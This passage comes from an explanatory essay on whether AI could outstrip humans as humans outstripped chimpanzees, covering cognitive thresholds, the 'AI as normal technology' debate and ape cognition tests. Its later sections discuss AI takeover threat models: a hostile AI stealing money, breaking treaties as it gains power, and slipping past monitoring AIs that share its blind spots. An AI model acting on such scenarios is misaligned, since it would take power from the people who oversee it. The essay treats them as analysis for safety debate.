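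He therefore thinks AI will never be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. He quotes Hanson, who argued that goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans have several sciences of mind. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that we can already use physics to work out how much a computer built around an entire star could calculate. No chimpanzee knows anything like this about humans. But such knowledge is very general, like knowing the rules of chess, which is enough to know what moves a grandmaster can make but not enough to beat one.

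Whether a change counts as going from zero to one also depends on how you describe it. The food people eat contains roughly 30 quintillion joules a year, and their technology uses about 600 quintillion, or twenty times as much. The sunlight reaching Earth carries several thousand times the energy that technology uses. In Vinding's terms, the twentyfold increase was a leap, but a further thousandfold increase would be more of the same. Physics is also an awkward example. In 1900 astronomers could already predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. Relativity and quantum mechanics barely changed those predictions, yet they helped engineers build nuclear reactors and transistors.

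### How far across the threshold people are

Yudkowsky addressed a version of this objection in 2013, in a long chain of points and counterpoints. He started from the fact that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. Any power that comes from numbers and communication is not evidence of what a better brain can do by itself. He compared this to a portfolio that returned 20% last year, where the more of that return came from shares, the less came from bonds.

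One reply is that communication is useless without a brain that has something to communicate. Yudkowsky suggests that chimpanzees wired together so that skills passed directly from one brain to another would probably not understand linear algebra even in a million years. The critic can accept this and still argue that speech and writing changed how thinking accumulates across people and centuries, and that if this change was a threshold, a better brain cannot cross it again.

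Yudkowsky answers that people may be only 1% of the way across. They pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills, like "thousands of mutually telepathic Einsteins". He then raises the objection that the first 1% may have brought most of the benefit.

A simple formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the best-informed member of a population can draw on all of their own work and on a share *c* of everyone else's. In a population of *N*,

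effective labour = 1 + *c*(*N* − 1).

| Population *N* | Share passed on *c* | Effective labour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | about 1 million |

In a population of a hundred million, going from passing on nothing to passing on 1% of what each individual learns multiplies effective labour by a million. Going from 1% to everything multiplies it by only another hundred. The first step is so large that a thousand individuals who pass on 1% outdo a hundred million who pass on nothing. After that step, a larger population can make up for passing on less, so a hundred million who pass on 1% are far ahead of a thousand who pass on everything.

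In absolute terms, though, the later gain is larger, because the first 1% adds a million units and the rest adds 99 million. But ratios seem the better measure of one species' advantage over another, so on this model perfect communication would not repeat the step from ape to human. A hundredfold advantage would still be overwhelming in most contests.

The result also depends on population. For a thousand individuals, the first 1% multiplies effective labour by 11 and the remaining 99% by 91. The first 1% brings the larger multiple only when the population exceeds 9,801. Early humans lived in small groups, so in this model they would have gained little at first from being able to share knowledge. Most of the benefit would have come later, as more people exchanged what they knew, which fits Vinding's late date for the leap.

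AI developers can raise *N* along with *c*. A hundred million AI copies that shared everything would have an effective labour of 100 million, a hundred times that of the same number of people who pass on 1%. Ten billion copies would have an effective labour of 10 billion. This kind of growth depends on the supply of computers and can continue after the threshold has been crossed. The formula exaggerates the gain if copies duplicate each other's work.

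Small cognitive gains may also not yield steady gains in power. Yudkowsky points out that making an impure pile of uranium slightly purer achieves almost nothing until *k*, the number of new neutrons per neutron, passes 1. Culture may have a similar tipping point. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated populations whose members could learn alone or from others, and whose brains could evolve to hold more knowledge. They found that a species comes to rely on learning from others only if knowledge passes between individuals very accurately, relative to how well each could work things out alone. Under narrow conditions, this can start a runaway process in which accumulated knowledge favours larger brains and larger brains accumulate more knowledge.

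People have to copy skills accurately because errors compound. If each generation passes on 85% of a skill and nobody makes improvements, about 20% is left after ten generations, compared with about 90% if each passes on 99%. People must therefore already copy individual skills quite accurately, and a machine could improve on this only a little. But any one person learns only a tiny part of what everyone else knows, probably less than 1%, so a machine has much more room to improve how widely knowledge is shared.

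Yudkowsky also asks why printing and the Industrial Revolution seemed to bring more than speech or writing had, if the first step brought most of the gain. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists further improvements in how people pass on knowledge, from deliberate teaching to compulsory schooling, though compulsory schooling was a response to industrialisation as well as a help to it. In laboratory experiments, too, designs for things like paper planes and baskets are more likely to improve over successive groups of volunteers if the volunteers can teach or talk to each other, according to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*.

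This is reasonable evidence that people had not fully crossed the threshold when they began to write. It doesn't show that later steps were as large as the first in relative terms. Suppose speech and writing had raised *c* from 0 to 0.001 in a population of a hundred million, and printing had then raised it to 0.01. Printing would have added nine times as much effective labour as speech and writing did, but it would have multiplied the total by only ten, compared with a hundred thousand for speech and writing.

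### Whether anything is beyond human thought

The second proposed threshold appears in Greg Egan's 2002 science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder*. In it, a "General Intelligence Theorem" implies that once a mind reaches the human level, it can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future has many human-level minds running on fast computers, but no superintelligences.

Egan holds something close to this view outside his fiction. In *Interview with Greg Egan (2009)*, he said that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac could, except respond to events in real time. He suspected that minds are similar. Billion-year-old aliens might think faster and know more, but with "enough patience, and a very large notebook" people could understand whatever the aliens had to say.

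The comparison relies on a basic result in computer science. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that follows simple rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, it can carry out any calculation a person could do by following definite steps. A computer with a few basic abilities and enough memory can therefore calculate anything that any other computer can.

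The physicist David Deutsch claims more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, reproduces his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he says, Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

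This leaves out the possibility that a fact has a natural explanation that some minds can grasp and ours can't. Before humans evolved, no animal on Earth could understand quantum theory, but it was no more supernatural then than it is now.

Deutsch addressed this in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that if aliens had specialised brain tissue for concepts that we lack, that tissue would still be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could calculate the same signals and send them to a human brain. Perhaps it could, but then the universal explainer is the person plus the device. Patel doubted that anyone could easily expand the brain's speed and memory in this way. People without the device would still be in the position Rees described, even if they might understand much more after an operation that surgeons can't yet perform.

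Patel also cited a national survey in which 21% to 24% of American adults could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether everyone could learn quantum computing if all people are universal explainers. Deutsch said yes, except for people with brain damage or similar defects. He said the rest lack the right "software", much as someone who never wants Mandarin enough to study it will never speak it. Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins alike because of some feature that nobody has measured.

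That is possible, but the unmeasured feature would need to have a very strong effect across different homes. Even if Deutsch is right about the cause, the differences can last a lifetime. For example, someone who would have needed a completely different upbringing to learn quantum computing will not be able to design quantum computers next year.

Deutsch conceded that an ape could probably be given a fully human intellect through intricate changes to its neurons, despite its smaller memory, though he called this a guess. If he is right, the species differ mainly in software, and both already have the hardware he considers universal. Since that hardware has not protected chimpanzees from human power, humans' safety from AI would depend on whether human software is also the best possible, which no theorem about computers establishes.

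Deutsch argues that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a single jump and that AI would need the same jump. In his 2011 book he said that even chatbots much better at imitating people would not be on a path to AI. Language models have since progressed gradually from imitating text to writing software and doing mathematics. Deutsch could say that they still don't think in the relevant sense, but gradual progress has gone further than one would expect from his argument.

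### Computing an answer and understanding it

Yudkowsky considers universality a much weaker argument than communication. Many people have tried to learn linear algebra and failed, and some probably never could. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra, but the person running the simulation would not, because nothing in their own brain would represent the subject in a usable way. Yudkowsky adds that an immortal mouse could be trained to do the same and would still be a mouse.

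The example counts against any argument that goes directly from universal computation to universal understanding. Deutsch does not rely on that step alone, since he treats explaining as a separate ability. But universal explanation lacks the mathematical proof that universal computation has. The only evidence for it is the record of human science, which can't include explanations that humans are unable to think of.

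Some of Egan's readers made more practical objections. One noted that the chess program Rybka played about 400 rating points better than Chessmaster on the same hardware, enough to score about ten points in eleven games. Another observed that understanding a complicated relationship requires holding many parts in mind at once, so a notebook may not make up for a small working memory.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Egan that there is a ceiling. In *The Singularity Is Far*, he rejects the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Turing machines can do things that simpler devices called finite automata can't, but nothing is as far beyond Turing machines as they are beyond finite automata. His conclusion is less comforting than Egan's, though, because Turing machines can still differ in speed. People might be able to understand a future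 run by fast AIs "only" by replaying it in "extreme slow motion".

He gives the example of a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than normal. Following one day of that person's thoughts at an ordinary pace would take 27 years. A general who fully understood the enemy's plan only 27 years after the battle would still have lost. Aaronson himself thinks that there can be a limit on what is computable and still be abilities far above human ones. On the podcast AXRP (2023), he said that he had no reason to think the human brain was the limit.

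The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He means this as a warning against expecting too much from fast computers, but it also counts against the view that minds differ only in speed and memory. If people have some other ability that dogs lack, a machine could also differ from people in more than speed and memory.

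Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, is less sure about the dog. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), he suggests that with thousands of years of training it might learn to play a decent game, since its brain consists of networks much like ours. He admits that this is speculation until someone can test it on an accurately simulated dog. If dogs are also above Egan's threshold, then a species can be above it and still have little power.

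### Whether the human level is special

Both versions of the one-time view give humans a special place, either as the first species to cross the threshold that matters or as a species whose minds nothing can surpass in kind. Walsh distrusts such claims. Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin showed that we differ little from the apes, so Walsh expects AI to show that human intelligence is not special either.

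Walsh is arguing against people like Bostrom, who had written that AI would spend only a short time near the human level before surpassing it. Walsh asks why that level should be a tipping point, and whether "human level" means the average person or the most intelligent one who ever lived. He allows that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, and in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but without runaway growth. His objection applies equally to the idea of a ceiling at the human level.

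Egan had anticipated this. He accepts that science has repeatedly removed humans from the centre of things, but thinks the process has a limit because abstract reasoning makes us the equals of anyone else who has it. Yampolskiy similarly replies to Walsh that the human level is special because, by the Church–Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and memory is equivalent to a universal Turing machine. The immortal mouse shows the weakness in this argument, since a threshold that a mouse can cross does not single out humans.

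A better reason to treat the human level as important is that people build AI. A machine as good as its developers at research could begin to do their work. Walsh replies that this argument assumes its conclusion, because people may not be intelligent enough to design a machine that could start a runaway process. He is right that matching the developers does not guarantee runaway growth. But the human level would still matter in practice, because people would no longer be the only ones who could do AI research.

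Even this point is hard to locate when abilities are uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel regard general intelligence as success with many kinds of goals in many settings, not as a single capacity. An AI might therefore cross one threshold, such as sharing everything it learns, long before it matches a person at judging which experiments are worth doing.

### Thresholds that may lie ahead

Yudkowsky's general answer is that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people keep finding new gains. He sees no reason to expect them to stop at any particular point. He readily believes that our ancestors crossed important thresholds, but is less willing to believe that so young a species is 99% of the way across one, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He is also "extremely skeptical" that no thresholds lie ahead.

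He names a few abilities that humans lack, such as expanding their minds onto new hardware, carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error and rewriting their own source code. Rewriting its source code would let a mind build new ways of representing whatever problem it faced. He argues that if any kind of mind can quickly do that for almost every solvable problem, then humans are below the real threshold of generality.

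Such a threshold might be hard for a machine to cross. Yampolskiy points out that people already have access to their own source code, their DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their intelligence. An AI that only equalled its programmers might understand its own workings just as poorly, and nobody knows how much more intelligent it would have to be to understand them.

Improvements might also keep shrinking. In Walsh's example, each generation of a system improves by half as much as the one before, so its ability never more than doubles. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... That is true, but the sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. A machine whose gains followed that pattern could improve without limit and might still never repeat anything like the step from ape to human.

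The view that the step cannot be repeated would be strongest if human-level abstraction were enough to understand nearly every useful technology. Yudkowsky calls this the "end of science" scenario. He finds it striking that all the future technologies people can now imagine, such as machinery built atom by atom, seem to be within human understanding. But people could hardly have imagined technologies beyond their understanding.

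## The case that people with technology and AI are unlike chimpanzees

Even if the step from ape to human could be repeated, people would be in a different position from chimpanzees. Chimpanzees had no technology or institutions when humans appeared, whereas people already run a technological civilisation and can use AI themselves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it.

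### Capability and power

People had modern brains long before they had much power over the planet. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conclude in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that human intelligence is special because of our mastery of tools, and they count AI among the tools. A better AI system can therefore raise human ability too. The village-idiot-to-Einstein scale compares minds without tools, so it leaves out nearly everything that lets people fly or cure infections.

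"AI as Normal Technology" splits intelligence into capability, which is roughly how well someone or something performs a task, and power, which is how much it can change the world. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it says the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning about advanced AI. A chess program has superhuman capability at chess but no power, while a mediocre president has a great deal of power.

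Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yudkowsky's definition is close to this one, but it includes the word "efficient", which partly answers the objection because Stalin had the resources of an empire.

Capability and power can still be connected over time. *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy* notes that a child is intelligent before she controls a power grid, but argues that over long enough periods intelligence tends to show up as control of more resources, with humans as the clearest case. If that is right, the distinction between capability and power gives people time to respond to a more capable machine, but doesn't guarantee that they will stay more powerful than it.

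### Tasks that reward extra thinking

How much power a more capable machine could gain depends partly on how many tasks reward extra thinking. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human performance. He thinks most tasks are unlike chess, where the limit is computation and a faster machine therefore wins easily. Writing has an intrinsic limit, because a clear letter can't get much clearer, and in medical research the limit is knowledge that nobody has yet.

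Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

The Brier score can illustrate the argument about forecasting. It is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if not), so lower is better. If 70% of a set of events happen and nobody can tell the events apart, a forecaster who always says 70% will average 0.21. One who always says 60% will average 0.22, so even a perfect reasoner would improve on that by only 0.01. But if a cleverer forecaster finds evidence that two thirds of the events have a 95% chance and the rest only 20%, the average falls to 0.085. How close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy therefore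 depends on how much evidence they have overlooked.

Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at virtually every task within two years. He argued that evolution on the savannah did not select for the best possible Brier score (a measure of forecasting accuracy), so there is no reason to think humans have reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people using technology, not unaided brains. They said that better polling and training improve human forecasts, and that AI can improve them further.

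Letting people use AI makes the comparison harder for them to lose but also less reassuring, because a person who simply repeats an AI's forecast will always do as well as the AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that both predictions are already failing.

### Long-term strategy

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that extra intelligence helps less with long-term decisions. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. But they doubt that it would be much better than people at running a company or a country, because so many unpredictable people affect the outcome.

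They compare this to weather forecasting. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error is 64 times its original size. That takes six doublings, or 12 days. Measuring the initial conditions a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings, so the forecast lasts 32 days instead of 12. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days.

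Barak and Edelman draw evidence from human careers, using cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests that Dal Bó and colleagues matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
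| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

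The data support this argument less than they appear to. Doctors, like chief executives, don't come from the top 0.1% in intelligence, but that doesn't mean intelligence matters little in medicine. Among chief executives, average scores rise with company size, which is the opposite of what one would expect if harder strategic jobs rewarded intelligence less. The table also partly reflects how people get these jobs, since medical schools select on academic results, while boards also look for experience and contacts.

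Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, and the reward may arrive only after many actions. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through 100 actions 37% of the time but through 1,000 only 0.004% of the time, which leaves it almost nothing to learn from. This argument that long tasks are hard to train for was stronger in 2022, when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and similarly simple settings. Developers have since used it to train models that write software and carry out long tasks, partly by rewarding intermediate results, so long sequences of actions are less of an obstacle than the calculation suggests.

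One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that works. Another said that scientists also make long-term plans, citing Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

A further objection is that humans gained power over chimpanzees while pursuing other aims, without a long-term strategy to do so. An AI that was much better at many short tasks, such as making money or breaking into computers, might gain power in the same way.

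### Whether limits outside the machine would hold

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on obstacles that better AI would not remove. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam with electricity, for instance, did not see much benefit until they reorganised their factories. Law, regulation and the time that experiments take cause further delays.

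They cite OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. But they also report that use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This change to the product removed much of the obstacle without users having to learn anything.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the argument's premise. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that calculations about what it can't do will be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design will not overcome obstacles outside the machine. But in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

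Only some of these obstacles would restrain a hostile AI. An AI that was breaking into computers to steal money would not wait for a regulator's approval, as a hospital does because it obeys the law, and would not need its victims to adopt anything. It would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to be built, unless it could get what it wanted without them.

Other critics question how reassuring slow change is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that a gradual transformation can still be unlike any before it. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis by the software developer Steve Newman, points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered a timescale of decades quite fast. Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), finds AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. A company can roughly predict what a new electric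 motor will do before switching it on, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

### Holding the resources first

Humans didn't have to take their first tools or weapons from chimpanzees. An AI would start in a world where people control the data centres it runs on, the power stations that supply them, the banks and the armies. People can refuse it access, and they have courts and police to deal with anyone who helps it. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, because an AI would need to gain power from people who already hold it.

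Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who imagine that artificial general intelligence will simply dissolve human institutions. Their criticism is fair, since courts, firms and governments have outlasted many new technologies. But people may hand over control bit by bit because it is convenient or profitable. A bank that lets an AI approve loans still owns its money, although it no longer decides who borrows it.

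Narayanan expects most future work to be telling AI what to do and keeping it under control. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that this is hard to reconcile with an interview in which he described chief executives deferring to AI on most or all of their big decisions. A commenter replied that fairly narrow tools could give such advice. They may be able to, but an executive's control would still depend on recognizing bad advice.

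People in institutions already have to judge evidence that they could not have produced. Judges can rule on medical evidence, for example, because other doctors will challenge it in terms that a judge can follow. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares authority in existing institutions, where differences in ability are bounded, with the authority of an imagined superintelligence, where the difference is radical. If an AI gave evidence that no person could follow, a court would need another AI to challenge it, and would then have to decide which AI to believe.

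### Knowing what a mind is

People, unlike chimpanzees, have sciences of mind, so even before any machine could seek money and computing power, they could work out that one might. Early warning matters because some precautions, such as treaties or secure hardware, take years to put in place.

Conitzer describes a limit to general knowledge of this kind in a chapter about instructing superintelligent AI. He is concerned that the AI would have options "that we humans could not have dreamed of" and that our concepts don't cover. He sets aside whether it would want to obey and whether it would take instructions too literally. People can't give a machine useful instructions about an option they have no words for, even if they can tell it which of two known options to prefer.

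Some precautions don't require people to imagine what an AI might do. For example, a laboratory can refuse to synthesise any AI-designed molecule, whatever its purpose, until people have approved it. The drawback is that people must then either understand each design or reject many useful ones.

### Bargaining and trade

A common reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people instead of harming them is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks ants could do many useful jobs for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or finding leaks within walls, so she rejects the usual assumption that people don't trade with ants because ants have nothing to offer.

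Grace also estimates a wage for the ants. An ant eats about 2 mg of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kg a day, which costs about $3 if it is sugar. Grace allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal's carcass, so she calculates that it could move about 70 g a day. She estimates that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour. Both sides could gain, but people cannot tell the ants what they want or promise to pay them.

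People and AI can talk to each other, so an inability to communicate would not prevent them from trading. Nor would they need to share every concept. Grace says that for ants, "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough to start with. Monkeys at a temple in Bali make a similar trade. They steal tourists' belongings and hand them back for food. However, trade can make the weaker side better off without giving it any control. The monkeys get fruit, but people still decide what happens to the forest around the temple.

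Trade also protects the weaker side only while that side has something worth buying. Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants could be to us. In standard economics, even someone who is worse at everything can gain from trade. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour from research would do better to pay a person $20 for an hour's cleaning than to stop work and clean. But if it can run a robot that cleans equally well for $1 an hour, it has no reason to pay the person more than $1, which may not buy enough food to live on.

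Agreements also have to be kept. In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which reserved the Black Hills of Dakota for the Lakota and their allies. Prospectors found gold there six years later, and in 1877 Congress took the land. The Supreme Court upheld an award of compensation in 1980, but the government has never returned the hills. The Lakota could communicate well and had a written treaty, but they had no way to make the stronger side keep it.

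An AI would have some reason to keep its word if it needed people's cooperation later, or if other AIs would refuse to deal with a cheat. Both reasons weaken as the AI gains power.

### AI on the human side

Chimpanzees had no help from anything as capable as humans. People may be able to use one AI against another, so Barak and Edelman think it is a mistake to compare an AI with people alone. They instead compare an AI that pursues its own long-term goals with people helped by AIs built for short tasks. In their thought experiment, one firm is run entirely by AI and the other has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers.

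An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive could check later whether market share had risen. The AI-run firm's strategy might be like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after analysis of millions of possible replies. Nobody could check it in advance, and Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would accept it on trust. They conclude that the AI-run firm would have little advantage, though experiments are needed to find out how well people and AI work together.

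A tool such as a mechanical digger usually adds to its owner's power because it does nothing on its own. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so it adds to its owner's power only to the extent that it chooses what the owner would want. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a fourth centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people. It finds that AI's power is currently most obvious in deciding what people take to be true and how they interpret it. A minister whose AI assistant selects all her evidence may have less control over policy than she thinks, even if the assistant has no ambitions of its own and is only doing its job badly.

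Barak and Edelman suggest building AIs that have only short-term goals, and perhaps extracting useful parts from systems with long-term ones. They also recommend using AI to write software with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which would keep out both human hackers and hostile machines. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People took thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it.

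Narayanan and Kapoor are even more confident. They say people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard", though the AI Futures Project disagrees.

How well this works depends on how reliable the defending systems are. Suppose a monitoring AI catches 95% of harmful actions. If a hostile AI makes 20 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. But if people shut it down the first time it is caught, the chance that it succeeds before being caught is only 5%. The monitor therefore offers little protection if people respond to many small attempts with only a warning, but works quite well if they act on the first detection. It works less well if a single success does irreversible damage.

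The calculation also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being caught. A monitor based on the same model as the agent it watches may have the same blind spots, so an action that gets past it once may get past it every time. Using a different model helps, but developers train their models on much the same text and by similar methods. Mathematical proof avoids this problem for software whose requirements people can state exactly, but nobody can yet state the requirements for honest advice that way.

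## How chimpanzees and humans compare in cognitive tests

All the arguments so far rely on a difference between human and chimpanzee minds, but few of the writers say how large it is. Premise 1 of the returns argument is that the difference is small, but whether it looks small depends on whether we compare genes, brains or evolutionary time. Another way to measure it is by behaviour. For decades psychologists have given apes and people the same problems and counted how many each species solves.

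### Sixteen tasks for apes and toddlers

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) made the best-known comparison in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They gave the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks, to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concern the physical world. The other six concern the social world and include tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others see, want or believe.

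The team wanted to decide between two explanations of the large human brain. If a large brain improves thinking in general, children should beat apes in both halves of the test battery. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from the people around them, young children should be ahead only in the social half. Children of two and a half were suitable because they could talk but had not yet been to school.

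In most tasks, a tester sat behind a clear panel or mesh, hid a reward in one of two or three places, and let the child or ape choose by putting a finger through a hole. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Task | What the subject had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where a reward is | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
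| Rotation | Follow a reward through a rotation | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a reward that changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Pick the larger quantity | 71 | 66 | 64 |
| Addition numbers | Pick the larger quantity after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Find a reward from the sound it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Find a reward from how it changes an object's appearance | 83 | 68 | 64 |
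| Tool use | Reach a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Tell a working tool from a useless one | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| **Physical average** | | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching someone do it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Comprehension | Use a person's cue to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing | Gesture to obtain a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |
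| Attentional state | Suit the gesture to what the person is attending to | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where someone else is looking | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | See what someone is trying and failing to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
| **Social average** | | **74** | **36** | **33** |

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high as the chimpanzees on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special social skills and found no support for a general cognitive advantage.

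The tie in the physical tests depends on the tool-use task, which consisted of a single trial and on which chimpanzees did three times as well as children. Without it, the physical averages would be about 73% for children and 67% for chimpanzees. The social gap also depends heavily on one task. Social learning took only three trials but makes up a third of the social average, and without it the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. Without both tasks, children would lead in both halves, but by more in the social one.

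Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that their results could also mean that humans specialise in understanding causes nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts. The children beat the apes on all three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting. Such a speciality would matter a good deal for the returns argument, because scientists also reason about unseen causes, such as germs and gravity.

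In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes. A later study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, reported a similar result for ravens. It seems more likely that the battery misses much of what larger brains are good for than that apes' larger brains bring them little, because the tasks reflect problems that all primates face, such as finding food and keeping an eye on rivals. Since baboons do about as well as chimpanzees on the battery, it is unlikely to reveal much about the abilities behind engineering.

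The test battery can detect differences between closely related species. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) found that bonobos were better at theory of mind, while chimpanzees were better at using tools and understanding physical causes. The two species are genetically very similar, so a species' relative strengths can change without much genetic change.

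### Remembering numerals at a glance

Russell's remark that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people fits a famous experiment at Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, by Inoue and Matsuzawa, describes tests of three chimpanzee mothers and their young, who had all learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest version, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared briefly and then turned into white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

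In a memory test using numerals on a screen, a young male chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% right, even when the numerals appeared for only 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to move around the screen. Nine university students did worse as the display time got shorter, and at 210 milliseconds they scored far below Ayumu. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

Ayumu had much more practice than the students, because he did ten sessions of 50 trials in the comparison and each student did only one session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and their accuracy rose to match his. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, turned the task into an online game. About 170 people played, and 66 came within 5% of Ayumu's score for five numerals. The game was easier than Ayumu's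 task because it always used the numerals 1 to 5, without gaps. Half the players also did no more than 24 trials, so luck may have helped some of the 66.

People fall behind chimpanzees again when there are more numerals. The online players got nine numerals right in 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%, and the best player at that level managed 18%. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals at the same speed. Matsuzawa writes in *Primate Memory* that no human has matched the chimpanzee Ayumu on a related task with nine numerals, even after much practice. In that task, players can look at the numerals for as long as they like before touching the first one, which makes the others disappear.

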